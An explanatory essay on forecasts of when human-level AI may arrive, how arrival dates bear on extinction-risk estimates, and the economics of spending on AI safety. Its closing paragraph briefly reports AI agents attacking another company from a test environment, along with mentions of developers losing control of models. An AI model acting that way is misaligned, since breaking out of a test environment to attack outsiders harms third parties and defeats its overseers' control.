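Forecasters on Metaculus expect a longer wait for general systems. In July 2026, their median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a harder target that includes assembling a model car. One of these medians moved later between 2025 and 2026, despite rapid progress. Both forecasts predate METR's November findings.

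### Why the dates could be too early

The most direct evidence for later dates comes from AI companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the tasks AI could handle in real research were much shorter than the trend implied, and that the gap was growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply.

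A likely reason is that a test needs tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas real research involves vague aims, large existing codebases and results that take weeks to judge. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems designed to track the automation of AI research. Its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require several things at once. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, though, because it hadn't published comparable figures. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, so both findings could be correct.

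A forecasting survey shows that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what the scores mean. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted AI results for the end of the year. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, twelve years earlier than the date from the latest survey of AI researchers. They predicted benchmark scores well overall. For example, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) says that a naive reading of this success would put the world on track for 2030. But forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

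The same survey contains evidence against a purely sceptical reading. Epoch AI reports that the forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Companies don't usually pay that much for systems that work only in tests, though revenue is a poor guide to whether AI can do research unaided.

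Growth in computing power may also slow, since spending on it can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in both training computation and the number of human researchers. In the figures Crox used, computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms contribute another 3-fold. If growth in computing power fell to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a gap that would otherwise take five years to close would take nearly eight. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed too, as it might with fewer chips for experiments.

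METR found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mostly but not entirely because of AI. If a system is eight years away at the old pace, a single, permanent doubling cuts the wait to four years. If the speed-up instead starts at twofold and itself doubles every year, the wait is just under two years. The November forecasts depend heavily on how far the speed-up grows, which can't be determined from one estimate at one company.

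Outsiders can't properly check the estimate either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, so it has some of the same problems as the time horizon. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate most needs far more concrete evidence.

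People may also choose to slow down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically possible. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had pointed out that if regulation delays AI by twenty years, a forecast that leaves it out will have missed one of the most important influences on the date. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter than that, but they show that the fastest possible pace isn't guaranteed. If AI arrives later because people slowed it down, the forecasts may still have been right about the technology.

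### What would move the dates most

The most useful evidence would be a repeat of METR's study at Anthropic and other companies, with enough published data for outsiders to check it. If the speed-up rose from twofold to threefold within six months, the case for human-level AI before 2030 would become much stronger. If it stayed near twofold while the systems kept improving, that would suggest bottlenecks that better AI doesn't easily remove.

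Data on real work could settle much of the disagreement between Naam and the AI Futures Project. Companies could publish how often AI completes week-long or month-long research projects without help, including abandoned projects in the total. METR could add tasks of that length to its tests, though timing people on month-long projects is slow and expensive. Figures for computing power in 2027 and 2028 will show whether its growth is slowing.

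The year 2027 will also be an early test of the November forecast. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally credible, one giving a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and the other a 20% chance. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, their confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to 33%. That one year of failure would be stronger evidence than decades of failure are in Davidson's model, because the forecasters expected success so soon.

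## How the arrival date changes the estimate of extinction

Extinction this century is not necessarily much more likely if human-level AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060. The difference depends on how likely arrival this century already seemed and on whether an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one.

### Combining dates with risks

Multiplying one chance of arrival by one conditional risk treats every arrival date as equally dangerous. A fuller formula divides the century into periods and gives each its own risk:

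P(extinction from AI by 2100) = Σ [P(arrival in period i) × P(extinction from AI by 2100 | arrival in period i)] + P(no arrival by 2100) × P(extinction from AI by 2100 | no arrival)

For each period, the formula multiplies the chance that human-level AI arrives then by the chance that it goes on to cause extinction. The sign Σ means adding these products over all the periods. The last term adds the risk from AI that never reaches human level.

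Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100. They think the earlier arrival would bring a 10% risk of extinction and the later one 5%. Leaving out the last term, their total is 4% plus 2%, or 6%. If new evidence then changes their arrival probabilities to 70% and 10%, the total becomes 7% plus 0.5%, or 7.5%. If they instead put the conditional risk at 8% whatever the date, the total is 6.4% both before and after the evidence.

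When the overall chance of arrival stays the same, the change in the total is

change = probability moved to the earlier period × (early risk − late risk)

In the example, moving 30 percentage points of probability to a period with 5 points more risk adds 1.5 points to the total. Once arrival this century is likely, an earlier date affects the century's total only through the conditional risk. A person who already gives arrival an 80% chance can raise their total by at most a quarter through a factor like Carlsmith's first premise, though someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive at all could raise theirs by much more.

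Some of the difference in estimated risk between early and late arrivals comes from stopping the count in 2100. If human-level AI brought a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, arrival in 2030 would mean a risk of almost 7% by 2100, and arrival in 2080 only about 2%. The later arrival would be no safer, because most of its risk would fall after 2100. If nearly all the danger comes within five years of arrival, the cut-off hardly matters except for arrivals in the 2090s.

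The arrival date affects the risk in the next decade much more than the risk over the century. The person in the example puts the risk of extinction at 8% if human-level AI arrives, whatever the date. If their chance of arrival by 2036 rises from 10% to 60%, and the danger follows soon after arrival, their risk for that decade rises from 0.8% to 4.8%, even though their total for the century remains 6.4%.

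Yearly rates can make two such estimates look further apart than they are. A 6% risk from 2027 through 2100 averages about 0.08% a year, while a 10% risk from 2027 through 2036 averages about 1% a year, more than twelve times as much. But someone who gives 10% for the decade might give only 12% for the whole period through 2100, twice the other estimate, because they expect people either to have died out or to have learned to control AI by 2036. If humanity is still alive then, they would put the average risk from 2037 through 2100 at less than 0.04% a year.

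### What experts forecast for slow and rapid progress

Few surveys have asked the same people to estimate the risk at different speeds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does so, using forecasts that LEAP, a monthly expert panel, made from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. For each scenario, the experts estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, again meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

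| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians. Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve up to 2030 and by five over the longer periods.

The formula helps explain the fivefold gap. If the rapid scenario amounts to the arrival of human-level AI, the experts' conditional risk for an early arrival is about 10%. Human-level AI could still arrive later in the century after slow progress to 2030. If it were equally dangerous then, the 2% estimate would imply only a one in five chance of a later arrival. The panel seems to expect a much higher chance, since the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median forecast of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Even if a slow start cut the chance of arrival to 60%, the conditional risk for a late arrival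 would be about 3%, a third of the risk for an early one.

This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two survey rounds. Part of the gap arises because a late arrival leaves fewer years before 2100. Some of the 2% may also come from AI below human level, which would make the implied risk from a late arrival even lower. Still, the calculation suggests that the experts expect the speed of AI development to affect how dangerous human-level AI is, as well as whether it arrives before 2100.

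In the rapid scenario, the median estimate rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by another five by 2100. Half of the century's risk therefore falls more than twenty years after AI has matched the best humans, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all the danger comes within a few years of that milestone. The low figure for 2030 is easier to explain, because the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of that year, which leaves almost no time for the finished systems to cause harm.

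The experts seem to think that fast progress increases the chance of the worst outcomes more than it increases the size of ordinary harms. The median expert expected the FBI to receive reports of $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 after rapid progress, about 50% more than the $46 billion expected after slow progress. However, a sum of money and a probability aren't directly comparable.

None of these forecasts is about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. Applying the same fraction here would give an extinction risk by 2100 of about 2.5% after rapid progress and 0.5% after slow progress. But nobody asked the panel for that fraction, and it could well depend on how fast AI progresses. AI that surpasses people at physical tasks could more easily reach the last survivors than AI that only assists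 people.

The forecasts also can't prove that speed causes the extra risk, because the two futures people were asked to imagine differ in more than speed. If AI surpasses people by 2030, governments will not have stopped it and the technology will have turned out to be easier than many expected. Either could raise the risk by itself. Asking for both figures in the same survey may also have encouraged respondents to give different ones.

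### Whether the scenario shares are probabilities

To get one overall risk from LEAP's forecasts, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. The panel's 23% for rapid progress can't be used directly as that probability, because it is a forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" in 2030.

The online writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that are easy to confuse: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of panellists will choose it. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. Their probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

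0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%, well above the 23% they believe.

The same belief can also lead to different forecasts of the share of votes, depending on the scoring rule. If 90% of panellists would vote "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would do so otherwise, the average share this person expects is again 36%. That is their best answer under the institute's rule, which penalises the square of the error. Under a rule that penalised the absolute error, their best answer would be 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

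Working backwards from a share s to a probability p requires two more numbers, the share a who would vote "rapid" if it were true and the share b who would do so if it were false:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

When 23% of a panel forecasts an event, the implied probability is 23% if the panel never makes mistakes. If 90% of the panel would forecast an event that is going to happen, and 20% would forecast one that isn't, the implied probability is only about 4%. If those rates are 80% and zero, it is about 29%. The survey didn't ask for either rate, so nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their answers.

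Many respondents probably never made these calculations. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it and given his own probability of rapid progress. If others did the same, the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording but defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question about progress would then have no agreed answer to score, while a question about the panel's vote would. Karger also argued that the collective judgement is more useful than any individual's, because even someone who will always insist that progress was rapid can try to predict what the others will say. He thought the error did not greatly affect the report's main results. titotal accepted the need for questions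 that can be scored, but proposed also asking people directly for their own probabilities.

A commenter on titotal's post also worried that the slow scenario is already ambitious. It includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Respondents only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes, but the label might still have led them to give too much weight to the faster scenarios.

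*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, is more useful here because it asked for probabilities that had to add up to 100%, although respondents still judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%, respectively.

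Good weights alone can't determine the total risk, because the LEAP comparison covers slow and rapid progress but not moderate progress. With the economists' weights, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 3.1% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 6.9% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. Using the disputed shares as probabilities instead, with 28% for slow and 49% for moderate, gives a range of 3.8% to 7.8%. Changing the weights moves either end of the range by less than one percentage point, while changing the assumption about moderate progress moves the estimate by about four. The dispute over the shares therefore matters much less for estimating the risk this century than for judging whether experts expect rapid progress.

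Those weights also predate METR's November findings about faster progress at Anthropic. Someone persuaded by the findings might now assign 60% to rapid progress, 30% to moderate and 10% to slow. If moderate progress carries a 5% risk, their total risk for the century would be 7.7%, compared with 4.5% using the economists' weights. This large change in expected speed would less than double the risk.

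### Why an early arrival may be more dangerous

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. Hiring more researchers can't always make up for this, because some studies need years of observation and others have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also need time to find out whether a method that worked on one generation of AI still works on the next.

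The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, it will probably come before any such restriction. If it arrives in 2040, governments will probably have had several years of experience with such restrictions.

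Governments can sometimes act faster than this suggests. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't meet the terms of LEAP's question because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that a government can intervene without waiting for a new law. However, blocking foreign users' access to a model doesn't reduce the risk that its developer loses control of it.

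An early arrival also leaves less time for warnings. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Combined, these figures imply roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. But if superhuman AI arrives before 2030, these figures suggest that a warning of that size may well not come first.

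Rapid progress might also weaken the institutions that would have to respond. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and the median expert expects the number to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at about 25% that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then. The effect on extinction risk is uncertain, because a more authoritarian government might find it easier to halt an AI project but could also punish people who reported dangers.

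### Why an early arrival may be less dangerous

One reason to prefer an earlier date is that there would be less spare hardware. Suppose human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has found yet, while the world's computing capacity doubles every year. If a company finds the idea in five years instead of today, it will have 32 times as much hardware to run the system on. It could then go from no human-level AI to an enormous number of copies almost at once, with little chance to study weaker versions. If it had found the idea earlier, a shortage of hardware would have slowed the change.

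This argument works only if software causes the delay. If human-level AI arrives late because chips are scarce, no surplus of chips builds up. The argument is also weaker now than when large computing clusters were rare. If Chan and colleagues are right that one company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, today's hardware is enough for a very sudden change. Further delay could still make that change larger, but an early arrival would no longer avoid it.

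Capable AI could also shorten humanity's exposure to other dangers by helping people prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Ord's estimates in "The Precipice" imply a risk of about 7% from causes other than AI over a hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly and safe AI would remove all of it, bringing AI forward by twenty years would avoid about 1.3 percentage points of risk. A twenty-year delay would then reduce the overall risk only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

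In the first example, a late arrival carries five percentage points less risk than an early one, so the delay would be worth it, but it would not be if the difference were only one point. The benefit lowers the total risk of extinction from all causes but leaves the risk from AI unchanged, so it belongs only in the estimate of total risk.

LEAP's experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to remove other dangers. After rapid progress, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and the chance of one related to AI at 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. After slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. With AI's risk at 2%, the total would be almost 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These are rough calculations from medians, and some forecasters thought AI would become so entangled with other threats that hardly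 any catastrophe would be unrelated to it. But if the experts expected AI to greatly reduce other risks, the remainder should have been clearly smaller after rapid progress.

On this evidence, the case that a later arrival would be safer looks stronger, but it depends on how people use the extra time and what causes the delay. Twenty more years with little safety research could achieve less than five years of serious work. A treaty that slows AI down would probably also include inspections and limits that make its eventual arrival safer. A delay caused by the failure of current methods might not improve safety, and earlier safety research could even become useless if the replacement methods work very differently.

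### Whether early dates produce high estimates

People who expect human-level AI soon tend to give higher estimates of the risk, but the link is fairly weak. Among the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the correlation between the expected year of AGI and the estimated risk was −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With so few respondents, that correlation is barely distinguishable from zero.

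In the 2022 tournament too, most of the disagreement about extinction risk must have come from what forecasters thought AI would do after it arrived. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom will say by 2100 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 87%, although only five of those experts answered. The two groups' estimates of extinction from AI were 0.38% and 3%. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 87% and kept the same conditional risk, their estimate would have risen only to about 0.44%. The groups differed more about arrival by 2050, at about 21% and 46%, but that roughly twofold gap is still much smaller than the eightfold gap in extinction risk.

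Economic forecasts show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about AI's long-run effects on the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Growth and employment are very different from extinction, but the finding makes it less surprising that people can agree on a date and still disagree about the danger.

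A correlation between early arrival dates and high estimates of extinction would not show that the early dates cause the high estimates. Someone who thinks intelligence is powerful and fairly simple to build may for that reason expect AI both to come soon and to overpower people. People may also pick up both beliefs together from friends and colleagues. Fear of AI might even lead people to expect it sooner, since those who are frightened may pay more attention to news of its progress.

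Better evidence would come from checking whether risk estimates change when forecast dates change. The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough test. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers' combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists, was 5% in both. If researchers believed that an earlier arrival was much more dangerous, that figure should have risen. However, the two rounds surveyed different samples, and researchers tend to answer in round numbers, which could have hidden a small increase.

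In LEAP, by contrast, the median estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. Each expert considered both scenarios, so a general tendency to worry about AI can't explain the gap. Most likely, experts think speed matters when asked about it directly, but their expectations about speed explain little of why some are more worried than others.

LEAP could test this by tracking individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked about AI's overall impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. If it did the same for arrival dates and extinction, it could check whether the people who now expect human-level AI sooner also raised their risk estimates, and by how much. It would have to ask for both the overall risk and the risk if human-level AI arrives by a fixed year. If only the overall estimate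 rose, forecasters would be treating arrival before 2100 as more likely but the technology itself as no more dangerous.

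## What a few percent is worth in ordinary cost-benefit terms

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of extinction was a few percent, they would still have to decide how much to give up to reduce it. Governments make similar choices about road safety and air pollution by putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. Applied to catastrophes, this method can justify spending large sums even if it counts only the lives of people alive today.

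### The sum for the United States

Cost-benefit analysis values safety by what people will pay for it. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer would die. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

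For a disaster that would kill everyone, the value of making it less likely is

population × reduction in risk × value of a statistical life

The United States has about 330 million people, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 330 million × 0.001 × $11.8 million, or about $3.9 trillion ($11,800 per American).

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses more cautious inputs. It considers nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tenth of humanity that forecasting panels use. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a disaster. Lowering the probability of one by 0.1 percentage points then saves about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. The paper also assumes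 the benefit comes only after ten years and discounts it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their proposed measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would pay for defences against pandemics, including a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, an $11.8 million value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

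The result is less secure if governments value lives as some health economists do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely enough to justify the full set of measures. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, it is worth half as much, and the full set fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower threshold dates from the 1990s and has no particular justification.

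Counting future generations would make the benefits much larger, but they think a democracy could not act on that argument because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, spending stops when the next measure costs more than people would pay for the safety it brings.

### The size of a risk and how far people can reduce it

The 0.1 percentage points in these calculations is the amount by which the measures reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate the total risk from all three sources at about 1.85% over ten years, but they don't multiply by that figure. Spending on prevention would be wasted if the risk of extinction were 10% and nobody could change it, while a measure that would halve a 0.2% risk is worth up to $3.9 trillion to Americans.

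The size of the risk still matters because a measure can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 5%, as Carlsmith originally estimated, a measure has to remove a fiftieth of it to achieve a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. It would have to remove about a quarter of the risk at the 0.38% estimated by the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, and five sixths at the 0.12% estimated by the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out a measure, but the measure has to remove a much larger share of the risk.

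There is little evidence that these measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but gives little reason to believe it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail. On their most cautious inputs, a $400 billion programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were 0.05.

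The $10 billion for AI breaks even much more easily. On the same inputs, it only has to lower the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. But someone still has to show that the research would change how companies build or use dangerous systems.

Two safety measures can also remove less risk together than the sum of what each would remove alone. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only 0.25. The same could happen with AI if better testing and tighter security guard against the same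 failures.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds this distinction into a formula. He starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The pandemic response shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a fairly small risk of death, though Jones doesn't claim that the response was the right size.

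In his model, people choose between consuming their income now and spending some of it to improve their chance of survival. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is zero, the best amount to spend is zero, however large the risk. For a rough answer, Jones uses 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, since a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 1.8%, so he suggests spending about that share of GDP.

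Jones's fuller model gives much larger amounts. He assumes that the risk is 1% over a decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in most of the cases he tried.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simpler calculation. On the same assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. This would cost each American about $8,500 for a reduction in risk worth about $3,300, at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix units of time, treating ten years as one period for spending but measuring the value of life in single years. If V were also measured in ten-year periods, it would be 18, and the rough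 answer would fall from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

This problem doesn't affect Jones's more basic point. Someone whose life is worth $10 million by this method should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's average income, to remove a 1% risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 6% of income a year. But this is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that.

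Spending 1% of GDP over ten years would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.085 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a larger reduction for about $1,200 per American. Their estimate implies roughly twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's main assumptions, although their measures also cover pandemics and nuclear war. All three largely agree on what a life is worth, so the case for large spending depends mostly on how effective it would be, which neither paper measures. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure for the right amount to spend.

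### How much risk faster growth could justify

That model takes the development of AI for granted, but safety measures may also delay its benefits. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by g a year and carries an extinction risk of δ a year. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

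δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for an average American today. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and they should stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the rule works.

Even at a yearly risk of 1%, people should eventually stop. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Once v reaches 10, further growth is no longer worth the risk.

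How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth when it is 3. With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

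The same paper also considers a single gamble, in which people face the whole risk when they first use the AI. They should accept it if the risk is below

1 − (well-being without AI / well-being with AI if people survive)

where well-being is the total over future years, with later years counting for less. The table shows the highest acceptable risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

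| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption doesn't justify much more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk because people are risking years of life to gain years of life. If γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% should accept the gamble, and someone who puts it at 6% should refuse. If AI also halves the death rate, both should accept.

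Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by spending money or waiting, and says his calculations apply once the risk can't go any lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower than those in the table.

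### What a delay would cost in lives

Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the panel that forecast the risks of slow and rapid AI progress also forecast some of the benefits. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of over a million deaths that year.

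Many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main reason for lower death rates in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high where cures already exist. Others thought AI might reduce poverty itself. Spending more on health care could perhaps save some of these lives, whatever happens with AI.

The experts also expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress, compared with 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, they expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate but half of what Jones assumed. If all these gains came at once, his formula with γ at 2 would put the highest acceptable extinction risk at about 9%, or only about 3% if growth were the only gain. Both figures are too high because the gains would take decades to arrive.

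Counting lives directly is simpler. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so saving 1.15 million people a year prevents as many expected deaths as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.014 percentage points a year. If a ten-year delay led to 1.15 million more deaths each year, it would have to lower the risk by at least 0.14 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused.

The panel's forecasts suggest that rapid progress could kill more people than it saves from these three diseases, at least until 2050. They put the chance of a global catastrophe by then at 5% with rapid progress, up from 1%. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the increase amounts to at least 32 million additional expected deaths. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases grew steadily from 2030, rapid progress would save about 12 million people by 2050. But this comparison leaves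 out all the other ways AI might save lives, which could matter more.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Nick Bostrom thinks the benefits to people alive today could be far larger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

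People who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live for about 1,400 years on average, while the average person today has about 40 years left. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added ten years, which is the gap in the panel's forecast for the United States, the limit would be 20%.

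These limits apply if the only choices are now and never, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Another year of waiting helps as long as, roughly,

fall in the risk that year / (1 − risk) > yearly chance of dying from other causes

Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the risk from AI is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, it falls by two points in the first year. Dividing that by the 80% chance of surviving AI gives 2.5%, the same as the yearly chance of dying, so waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best delay in his model is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. At 5%, it is zero. Valuing later years of life less makes waiting more attractive, and a 3% discount rate lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years.

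The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of people die each year, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. With this rate, in the example that starts at 20% risk, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7%, which would take about ten years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because people now alive will become more likely to die as they age, but it would still be much longer than eight months.

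In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours reaching the required capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. This plan works only if they can study it safely. In July 2026, agents attacked another company from OpenAI's test environment, which is a reason to doubt that they could. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a pause at that stage comes too late.

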